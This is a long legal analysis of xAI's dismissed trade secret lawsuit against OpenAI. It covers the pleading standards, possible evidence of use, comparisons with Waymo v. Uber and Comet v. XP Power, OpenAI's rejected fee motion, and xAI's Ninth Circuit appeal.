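OpenAI's motion gives this argument some support. In it, OpenAI objected that xAI had not said whether the person who heard the presentation had the technical knowledge to recognize its contents as confidential, which implies that a listener's expertise could matter. xAI's claim that OpenAI was lagging in reinforcement learning could also support the argument, because a team that has spent months failing to solve a problem is likely to notice when a candidate explains the solution.

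The argument is still limited, because experts can recognize that an idea is new to them without knowing that it is a trade secret. The candidate may have thought of it shortly before the interview or brought it from his doctoral work. Li had published widely, and researchers at different companies often arrive at similar methods independently. Many of the techniques a good engineer describes are part of his general skill, which he is free to take to a new job. Specialists could not conduct a useful interview if they had to treat every unfamiliar idea as a competitor's secret.

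The reply would be much more persuasive if it were about a specific method and a specific listener. An exact numerical setting for Grok 4's training is hard to mistake for general skill, especially if the candidate says that his team spent months finding it. The interviewer would learn nothing new from a broad remark that cleaner data gives better results.

xAI was in a position to supply some of these details. It knew its own methods, and it could have asked to file a description of them under seal so that the public would not see it. It also had an employee who could say which slides contained secrets. Finding out who attended the alleged presentation would have been harder, although OpenAI said that xAI had access to Li's email, where an interview invitation might have listed the participants. What the interviewers asked, and what they understood, would probably have required testimony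 from them or from Li.

### Why Lin allowed no further amendment

xAI again asked for the chance to file a revised complaint in six months. Its suit against Li was continuing, and it hoped that the suit would produce new evidence against OpenAI. According to heise online, Lin gave much the same answer as in March, saying that xAI should have obtained its evidence before suing. She called further amendment "futile" and dismissed the case with prejudice.

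Courts usually let a plaintiff try again if a better complaint seems possible. xAI had already filed three versions, and it proposed to wait for facts it did not yet have before filing a fourth. It was unclear whether six months would be long enough to get them, because Li, who has denied wrongdoing, was invoking the Fifth Amendment. He was the only person outside OpenAI likely to know firsthand what he had told its engineers.

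After the order, xAI could still look for that evidence in the Li case. For example, it could try to subpoena OpenAI's interview notes or question the people who met Li. But if the notes contained a request for Grok 4's training recipe, xAI would have to get the judgment reversed or reopened before it could add that request to a complaint.

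## What would show that OpenAI used the information

By June 2026 both of xAI's remaining theories were about how its secrets reached OpenAI, not what OpenAI did with them. Evidence of use would have made the case much stronger. Lin held that passively receiving a secret is not enough, but a company that knowingly uses a stolen secret is liable however the secret arrived. The case ended before xAI could demand such evidence.

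### Why a finished model reveals so little

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. Engineers choose the data mixture (the proportions of different kinds of text) and the rules for rewarding good answers, and these choices affect nearly all the weights at once. The finished model does not contain the code that trained it. Even someone with ChatGPT's weights could not tell which script or setting had produced a particular skill, and xAI could see only ChatGPT's answers.

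Beck Reed Riden called this the black box problem and quoted developers who admit to it. When an interviewer asked Altman in May 2024 how OpenAI's models work, he replied, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The quotation is a little misleading here, because a company may be unable to explain why its model reasons well and still have exact records of how it trained the model. Finding out whether an engineer took a setting from xAI depends on those records, and even a perfect understanding of the weights might not show it.

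Similar results are weak evidence too, because competitors read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. A company can also train its model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* recounted Musk's testimony, in his lawsuit over OpenAI's for-profit conversion, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. An unusual trait shared by Grok and ChatGPT may therefore have passed from OpenAI to xAI.

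Documents that a developer uses as training text are an exception. Beck Reed Riden described an experiment by researchers at Stony Brook University, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School, who gave GPT-4o and two other models extra training in expanding plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the extra training. If OpenAI had trained a model on xAI's documents, a similar test might recover some of them. But xAI mainly worried that OpenAI's engineers would learn from its methods, and that would not put xAI's text into a model's weights.

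### The kinds of proof

The table lists the main kinds of evidence that xAI could have looked for. In each case OpenAI could have offered an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Available before discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching source code | Both companies used the same public software | Only if the code is in a released product |
| Access and transfer logs | An old account copied files automatically and nobody opened them | Only the former employer's logs |
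| Records of training runs and design decisions | An engineer had read about the method or guessed well | No |
| Testimony | The witness misremembers or has a grudge | Only from people willing to talk |
| A sudden improvement in a product | The company's own research succeeded | Yes |
| Matching data center plans | Both companies used the same builders and suppliers | Partly, from permits, photographs and suppliers |

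A code repository holds a company's source code and a dated history of changes. An expert comparing two repositories would look for passages that match for no practical reason, such as the same misspelled comment. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), one of the cases Beck Reed Riden discussed, the court let a claim proceed because the competitor's products had the same peculiarities and bugs as Autodesk's. Those signs were visible in the products, but OpenAI does not publish the code it uses to train ChatGPT, so xAI would have needed a court order to make the comparison. The dates of the changes could be as informative as the match. Code that several people built up over months is probably OpenAI's own, while a large block that appeared complete soon after Fraiture arrived would need an explanation.

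xAI's logs ended at the two engineers' personal accounts and devices. OpenAI's logs could show whether the files later reached a company machine and who opened them. Searching for exact copies is fairly easy, because software can reduce each file to a short digital fingerprint and look for the same one elsewhere. However, changing one character changes the fingerprint, and the search would miss code that someone read on a private laptop and retyped.

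The best evidence of where a training method came from is probably the record of experiments that led to it. Developers typically try a setting on small models, compare the results and adjust it. If OpenAI had found a method itself, it should have records of failed runs and of arguments about what to try next. If it began using xAI's exact setting soon after Li's interviews and had no such records, it would be hard to attribute the setting to OpenAI's own research. The records could also clear OpenAI, for example by showing that it had used the method before it spoke to Li.

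Engineers could also testify about why they made a choice and who suggested it. Li's refusal to answer questions was a poor substitute for such testimony. xAI asked Lin to infer from his silence that he had shared its secrets with OpenAI. She replied in the Northern District of California's June 2026 order in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc* that even this inference would not show that OpenAI knew he was sharing xAI's secrets.

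A plaintiff can study a competitor's products without anyone's permission. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company sued its former chief executive and a start-up called AllRide. According to Beck Reed Riden, WeRide's expert thought nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would be useful. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

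This reasoning works best against a company with no earlier work of its own. OpenAI was developing language models before xAI existed and regularly released better ones, so an improved ChatGPT in late 2025 would have been consistent with its usual progress. Patent applications are another public source of evidence, but a company that had taken a training method would have good reason not to describe it in one.

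Data centers are more visible, since permits and aerial photographs can reveal part of a layout and construction schedule, and suppliers may know more. A general resemblance between the two companies' data centers would be weak evidence, because builders and chip makers probably give all their customers similar advice. An internal OpenAI schedule that repeated an arithmetic mistake from xAI's would be much stronger evidence, but xAI could get that schedule only through discovery.

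### Secrets that people can remember

Source code is the easiest of xAI's alleged secrets to trace, because copied code can be matched to the original. Training methods are harder to trace. According to the Northern District of California's order, xAI said that Li's slides covered its training recipes, including which had worked best and what problems had come up. An engineer could explain much of that in an hour without handing over a file, and the listener could then try the ideas in her own code, where a search for xAI's text would find nothing.

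Knowing what failed is also valuable, and using that knowledge leaves even less evidence. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague at a new job that a promising method stops working on large models. The new employer saves weeks by not trying it, and the only evidence is that it never ran the experiment.

If a finance executive used data center prices and delivery times he remembered from xAI at OpenAI, the company's later purchase orders and contracts would include dates and prices. Those records might show that his arrival changed how OpenAI bought equipment, but his experience alone could have had the same effect.

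### Waymo v. Uber

An earlier case in Lin's court, the Northern District of California, shows how a dispute over copied files can develop once both sides must produce evidence. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber in February 2017 over designs for lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with lasers. Judge William Alsup set out the early evidence in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017). Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, had downloaded more than 14,000 Waymo files in December 2015 and resigned the next month. In August 2016 Uber bought his new company for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

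Waymo found the downloads around October 2016 but waited to sue until it had some outside evidence. In December a supplier accidentally emailed a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. A public records request in Nevada then produced a document in which Levandowski's company described a lidar it had built in-house. Waymo also had a witness, a colleague Levandowski had told of his plan to "replicate" its technology. Uber accused Waymo of delay, but Alsup thought it was reasonable to wait for evidence of use. xAI had no comparable evidence when it sued OpenAI.

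The outside evidence was partly misleading. Waymo's expert concluded from it that Uber's device used a single lens to send and receive light, and so infringed Waymo's patents. Uber's current device did not have that design, and Alsup called the expert "flat-out wrong." But early discovery, including an inspection of Uber's devices, showed that two specific design details matched Waymo's. Waymo said it had reached one of them through months of trial and error, and Uber had no credible explanation of how it had arrived at the same choice.

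Uber searched its servers and found none of the 14,000 files. Judge Alsup was not reassured. He wrote in the Northern District of California's order that Levandowski could consult the files on his own devices, and that such misuse "might be virtually untraceable." He ordered Uber to take Levandowski off lidar work and to let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect its lidar source code, notes and emails.

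Waymo originally claimed more than 100 trade secrets but presented only eight at trial, according to Futurism's *A $245 Million Settlement Has Brought the Waymo v. Uber Legal Battle*. The trial began on 5 February 2018 and lasted four days before the companies settled, so the jury never gave a verdict. Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018) reported that Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Uber's chief executive said the company did not believe that any trade secrets had reached it, according to the Associated Press's *Uber, Waymo end trade secrets trial with US$245M settlement* (2018).

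The settlement also provided for an independent expert to review Uber's software. In 2019 Uber disclosed that the expert had made adverse findings about some functions of its self-driving system and that it would probably have to redesign them or pay a license fee, according to SiliconANGLE's *Expert finds Uber is still using Waymo self-driving car tech* (2019). In a statement carried by NDTV, Waymo said the findings confirmed that Uber had misappropriated its software. Uber gave no details, and the expert was applying a private agreement, so the findings are not equivalent to a court's. Still, the lawsuit had concerned only hardware secrets, and the problem in the software was identified only when someone with access to the code reviewed it.

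Uber had put the engineer who took the files in charge of the competing project. xAI did not allege that OpenAI gave Li or Fraiture a comparable role, so discovery might have turned up much less evidence against OpenAI than it did against Uber.

### Proving that the information was secret

xAI might still have lost even if it had proved that OpenAI used its information. A month after Lin's final dismissal, the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) despite strong evidence of theft. Three engineers had left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, and taken thousands of confidential documents to a competitor, XP Power, where they delivered complete product designs in nine days. While still at Comet, one of them had offered XP's headhunter a "turnkey" design, and the headhunter recorded the call and sent the recording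 to XP's executives.

The trial judge erred by instructing jurors that XP had to prove that the secrets were "readily ascertainable," meaning that others could have lawfully worked them out without much difficulty or expense. The Ninth Circuit held that under the DTSA the plaintiff must prove that the secrets were not readily ascertainable. This applies even if the defendant actually stole the information, because the question is what XP or others could have learned by proper means. The court ordered a new trial. One of the three judges dissented, believing that the evidence was strong enough for Comet to have won anyway. Comet applied to the Supreme Court for an extension in September 2026, so the ruling may not be final.

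A DTSA plaintiff therefore has to prove that it owned a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Proving that the information was a trade secret includes showing that it was not readily ascertainable. xAI would have had to answer experts who said that a competent team could have found its training settings in published papers or with a few cheap tests, and to separate its secrets from the ordinary parts of its code. Comet had based its damages on its total development costs, and the appeals court could not tell how much of that money Comet had spent on information that others could easily have obtained.

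Ownership can be difficult to prove when engineers have worked for several competitors. XP wanted to show that one of the engineers had brought some of the disputed technology to Comet from an earlier employer. In a companion ruling, the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude that evidence, but one judge dissented, reasoning that Comet had to prove it had lawfully developed or acquired what it claimed. OpenAI could have raised a similar question about xAI, given where xAI's founders had worked.

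*Comet* is also somewhat encouraging for AI companies that bring trade secret claims. XP had not released any product using the secrets by the time of trial, so a plaintiff that reaches discovery can prove misappropriation from the defendant's internal records alone.

California's own trade secret act requires the defendant to prove that the information was readily ascertainable. xAI had sued for misappropriation only under the DTSA, which gives plaintiffs an advantage earlier in a case. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* noted that under *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025) a plaintiff with only a DTSA claim doesn't have to identify its secrets in detail at the outset. A judge may still restrict discovery until the plaintiff identifies them.

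### How much a plaintiff should need before discovery

A company in xAI's position usually can't get facts about how its secrets were used without discovery, but it needs such facts to reach discovery. If the threshold for those facts is strict, some owners of stolen secrets will never find out what happened to the secrets.

The main argument for accepting that result is that the alternative is burdensome. Comet's legal fees exceeded $17 million by the end of its first trial. Plaintiffs are also tempted to fit their claims to whatever they find in discovery. Alsup criticized Waymo for claiming 121 secrets, many of them far too broad. He suspected that Waymo had worded one loosely in case Uber's design differed from its own.

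The burden also falls on employees. One Waymo manager who followed Levandowski swore that he had exported five documents for his work and taken no copies with him. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees. Even people who took nothing might hesitate to change jobs if it meant facing questions from a former employer's lawyers.

However, a strict threshold favors careful thieves. Waymo got its first evidence of use because someone sent an email to the wrong address, and a company shouldn't need such luck to have its claim heard. The threshold is hardest on the owner of a training method, who may find no outside signs of use even after a thorough investigation. Delay can also lead to lost evidence. Beck Reed Riden warned that a guilty defendant has the most reason to destroy its internal engineering records.

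Narrower discovery would reduce some of these burdens. A neutral expert could compare digital fingerprints of the files Li and Fraiture allegedly took with those of files in OpenAI's repositories, without showing either company the other's code. This would catch careless copying at little expense, but it would miss methods someone had remembered. If the expert found a match, xAI would have a good reason to ask for more discovery.

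## The dispute over good faith and the appeal

After the June 2026 dismissal, the two companies argued about whether xAI should have sued. On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that, hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to find that the suit "should never have been filed" and to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees.

In its October 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI had already argued that xAI's claims were "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith," according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back*. This was the last of fourteen affirmative defenses, which are reasons a defendant gives for why it should win even if the plaintiff's facts are true.

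### Why OpenAI said xAI sued

OpenAI argued that the suit was really aimed at xAI's own staff. In its answer, OpenAI said xAI wanted publicity that would threaten former employees and "chill further flight from xAI." The Daily Journal reported that OpenAI repeated the argument in its fee motion, telling Lin that xAI had sued for tactical purposes.

The original complaint gives this some support. xAI named several people who had moved to OpenAI without accusing them of any wrongdoing. An xAI engineer considering the same move could see that her name might appear in a federal lawsuit if she left. xAI had a legal reason to mention these people, since it was alleging a hiring campaign, but it could have described them without naming them, as it did with the finance executive, whom it accused of much more.

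OpenAI also complained about how xAI handled the first days of the case. xAI took five days to serve (formally deliver) the complaint, and more than a week after filing it had still not notified the lawyers it knew were representing OpenAI. It told the court it would serve OpenAI with a motion to link the case to the one against Li, and did so four days later. Meanwhile, Musk had already posted about the suit. OpenAI later argued that this showed "the public message was more important than the actual litigation," as quoted in Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*.

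This is weak evidence of bad faith, because federal rules give a plaintiff 90 days to serve a complaint and companies often publicize lawsuits they believe in.

It is more telling that xAI never asked for an emergency order against OpenAI. It had obtained one against Li five days after suing him, and a company that believes a competitor is using its source code would normally want a court to stop that immediately. But xAI would have needed evidence that OpenAI had the code or was about to get it, and the order against Li already required him to hand over his devices. The omission suggests that xAI knew its evidence against OpenAI was weak, though it could still have sincerely believed its allegations.

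Both companies said they had tried to deal with the matter before the suit. xAI said it had sent OpenAI warnings. OpenAI said its lawyers had written to xAI, explained that there was no evidence against OpenAI and asked for any facts xAI had. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI's lawyers would probably not have asked for facts unless xAI had already complained. The important question is whether xAI ever gave OpenAI something it could check, such as a file name, and OpenAI said xAI did not.

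xAI had no duty to accept a denial from the company it suspected. Its silence looked worse after the first dismissal, when it asked Lin for six months to look for facts of the kind that OpenAI said it had requested before the suit.

xAI may also have had more than one motive. Trade secret law is meant to deter people from taking files to a competitor, and a company that sues partly for that reason is using the law properly. Trying to frighten people out of changing jobs is different. The same lawsuit could have both effects, so the effect on xAI's staff doesn't reveal which one xAI wanted.

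### When a losing plaintiff has to pay

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under the DTSA, however, a judge may award reasonable fees to a winning defendant if the plaintiff claimed misappropriation in bad faith, or to a winning plaintiff if the defendant misappropriated the secret willfully and maliciously (18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(D)). A defendant can prove bad faith with circumstantial evidence.

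The statute doesn't define bad faith, and neither does the matching provision in California's trade secret act. In an article on the 2023 decision *Workplace Technologies Research v. Project Management Institute*, the law firm Holland & Knight (2023) described the test courts apply. The defendant must show that the claim was objectively specious and that the plaintiff brought or continued it in subjective bad faith. Even then, the judge may refuse to award attorney's fees.

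A specious claim looks sound but has no evidence behind it. Courts distinguish this from a frivolous claim, whose weakness may be obvious from reading it. Subjective bad faith concerns the plaintiff's state of mind. A defendant can prove it by showing that the plaintiff knew its claim had no merit, was reckless about whether it had any, or sued for an improper purpose such as blocking a competitor.

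One requirement protects a company with a good claim from having to pay merely because it detests the competitor it sued, and the other protects a company that honestly believes in a hopeless claim.

In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), a California appeals court upheld an award of about $1.6 million against FLIR under the state act. FLIR had sued two former employees who were planning a competing business, relying largely on the fear that they would inevitably use its secrets. The trial judge found that FLIR had sued to keep them from competing. OpenAI accused xAI of a similar motive, but OpenAI still had to show that xAI's claim was specious.

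### The contest over fees

OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90. According to Mondaq, it called this a conservative share of its spending because the request left out several people who worked on the case and the entire investigation before the suit. Partners on its legal team charged up to $1,573 an hour, and at that rate the request would cover about 660 hours of work.

The money can't have mattered much to either company. xAI had arranged for Li alone to receive more than six times that amount for his shares. A finding of bad faith would have mattered more to OpenAI, because a court would have confirmed what OpenAI had been saying about the suit since October 2025.

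OpenAI cited Lin's June order to argue that the claim was specious. She had written that xAI alleged at most the "passive receipt of trade secrets," which was not enough for liability. OpenAI cited the letters, Musk's post, the request for a pause, and xAI's decision to file again after the first dismissal as evidence of bad faith. Blumberg quoted OpenAI's lawyers as writing that xAI had "sued OpenAI first and looked for evidence later."

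xAI opposed the motion on 10 August. It argued that it had based the suit on evidence that former employees took its confidential information, so the suit was neither frivolous nor in bad faith, Clough (2026) reported. Lin's own rulings helped it here. She had issued a restraining order against Li, and in February 2026 she had written that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees.

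This evidence concerned the employees, not OpenAI. If Lin had required direct evidence of OpenAI's conduct, xAI would have had little to present. But people who take an employer's files when they leave for a competitor may well intend to use them there, so the copying gave xAI reason to suspect that its code might reach OpenAI.

On 30 September Lin refused the request. According to Konnath, Lin ruled that xAI's allegations ultimately fell short but were not objectively specious. OpenAI had to satisfy both parts of the test, so that finding was enough to defeat its motion, even if xAI had sued for bad reasons.

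### How a claim can fail twice without being specious

Lin had dismissed the case because the facts xAI alleged did not make OpenAI's liability plausible. To rule on the fee motion, she had to decide whether the claim had so little support that xAI should pay OpenAI's legal fees. Many claims brought honestly are too weak to survive dismissal but not weak enough to justify a fee award.

Suppose Firth, the invented translation company, finds that Ana copied its training settings the night before she left for Marlow. It sues Marlow, and a judge dismisses the complaint because it contains no facts about what Marlow did. Firth has lost, but its suspicion was reasonable and it had evidence of a theft. Now suppose instead that Firth's logs show that Ana copied nothing. Firth sues Marlow anyway because three more engineers are thinking of leaving, and its complaint describes an innocent email as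 a transfer of secrets. That complaint might look stronger than the first and even survive a motion to dismiss, but the claim would be specious.

xAI's case is mostly like the first example, with one possible exception. If xAI knew from Li's email that the recruiter's link led to ordinary hiring documents, as OpenAI said, its allegation about cloud storage would be good evidence of subjective bad faith. It would not make the rest of the claim specious, because the alleged copying of the source code did not depend on the link.

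The second dismissal added less to OpenAI's argument than it might seem to, because Lin had given xAI permission to file again. A plaintiff who uses that permission isn't acting in bad faith merely by failing again. When OpenAI filed its motion, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* made a similar point, calling bad faith "a considerably higher bar than being wrong twice in front of the same judge."

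The June ruling on passive receipt also concerned an unsettled legal question. Mondaq traced Lin's reasoning to the state court decision in *Silvaco* and cited *Business Solutions v. Ganatra* (2020), in which a federal trial court in California held that a person acquires a secret only by actively seeking to control it. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow either decision when it interprets the DTSA. Losing on an unsettled question does not by itself make a plaintiff's position specious.

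The standard for awarding fees should stay high for a practical reason. Owners filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before and the most since the DTSA took effect in 2016, according to figures from the research firm Lex Machina that Mondaq cited. The threat of fees discourages weak cases, but if judges awarded fees whenever a complaint failed, it would also discourage owners whose secrets really were stolen but who couldn't inspect the competitor's computers. OpenAI could reply that xAI had an easier way to find out more, by answering OpenAI's letters.

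### What xAI argues on appeal

xAI's notice of 13 July took the case to the Ninth Circuit, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. By 24 August it had filed its opening brief. MLex summarized the argument as being that Lin misapplied the DTSA, improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees, and set the bar for pleading too high. xAI said her decision gave "a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability."

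The ruling on passive receipt is probably xAI's best target under the first of these arguments, since the DTSA doesn't expressly require anyone to have asked for the secret. The ruling also suggests what xAI meant by a "roadmap." A company could invite a competitor's engineers to interviews, ask nothing improper and listen to whatever they chose to reveal. Lin's rule protects only the listening and not any later use, which weakens this objection, although the owner might never discover that use.

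Even if the appeals court agrees with xAI about passive receipt, xAI must also persuade it that the allegations about OpenAI's knowledge were adequate. Lin had found that xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was revealing trade secrets. Mondaq explained that xAI's inducement theory also depended on this knowledge, because OpenAI's continued interest in Li could suggest encouragement only if OpenAI understood what he had disclosed.

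The argument about former employees might help with that, depending on what those employees said. A statement from someone OpenAI had pressed for xAI's methods in an interview would be important because it would describe OpenAI's own behavior. Further allegations that employees took files when they left would add little, since Lin had already assumed that they did.

xAI also told the appeals court that OpenAI had run a coordinated campaign to poach its engineers and acquire secrets through them. It had stopped relying on that theory in its last complaint, which may cause it difficulty. In *Lacey v. Maricopa County* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff gives up a claim for appeal if it voluntarily drops the claim when amending. That rule probably ends the unfair competition claim. It's less clear what it means for the campaign, which was one of several theories behind a claim that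 xAI kept.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in the same federal district on 10 July 2026, is a useful comparison for xAI's complaint that the bar is impossibly high. Apple accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, of asking for its secrets. By Mondaq's account of the complaint, Tan, a former Apple vice president, used Apple's internal codenames to question candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews for "show and tell." Apple also says that Tan and colleagues at OpenAI gave recruits an internal document, marked "Need to Know," that described the security checks Apple makes when people leave, and that another former employee downloaded Apple files while already working for OpenAI. xAI alleged nothing comparable about OpenAI's managers. It relied on a recruiter's link and short messages, interview questions that Lin called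 routine, and copying by people who still worked for xAI. Apple's allegations are unproven, and OpenAI has said it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets." The allegations suggest that a company can sometimes obtain detailed facts about a competitor's conduct before discovery, but a competitor that asked for secrets more discreetly would leave less for a plaintiff to find.

### How the Ninth Circuit reviews the dismissal

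An appeals court reviewing this kind of dismissal applies the plausibility standard to the complaint without giving weight to Lin's conclusion. This helps xAI somewhat, since it only has to show that Lin was wrong, not that she was unreasonable. But the judges will generally look at the same complaint she did, and xAI can't repair it on appeal with evidence it has found since.

Appeal judges give a trial judge more leeway on whether to allow another amendment, especially when the plaintiff has already had several attempts. They would ask whether Lin abused her discretion, but would decide for themselves whether she was right that any new complaint would be futile.

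If the Ninth Circuit affirms the dismissal, the case against OpenAI is over unless the court agrees to rehear it or the Supreme Court takes it. xAI could not sue OpenAI again over the same events, but it could continue its separate case against Li. The ruling would have little effect beyond this dispute unless the judges publish it as precedent. A published ruling that passive receipt isn't acquisition would bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states.

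If the appeals court reverses, the case goes back to the trial court and xAI can seek OpenAI's interview notes, messages and engineering records. The facts would remain undecided, so OpenAI could still ask for judgment before trial if discovery produced no evidence for xAI's claims, or win before a jury. The appeals court could also reverse in part, for example by reviving the claim that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation but not the claim that OpenAI induced him to.

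The judges could instead agree with Lin that the complaint is inadequate but hold that she should have let xAI amend it again. xAI would then file a fourth version, and OpenAI could move to dismiss that one too. This result would help xAI much more if its suit against Li had produced new evidence by then, such as a message from an interviewer asking him how xAI had trained Grok 4.
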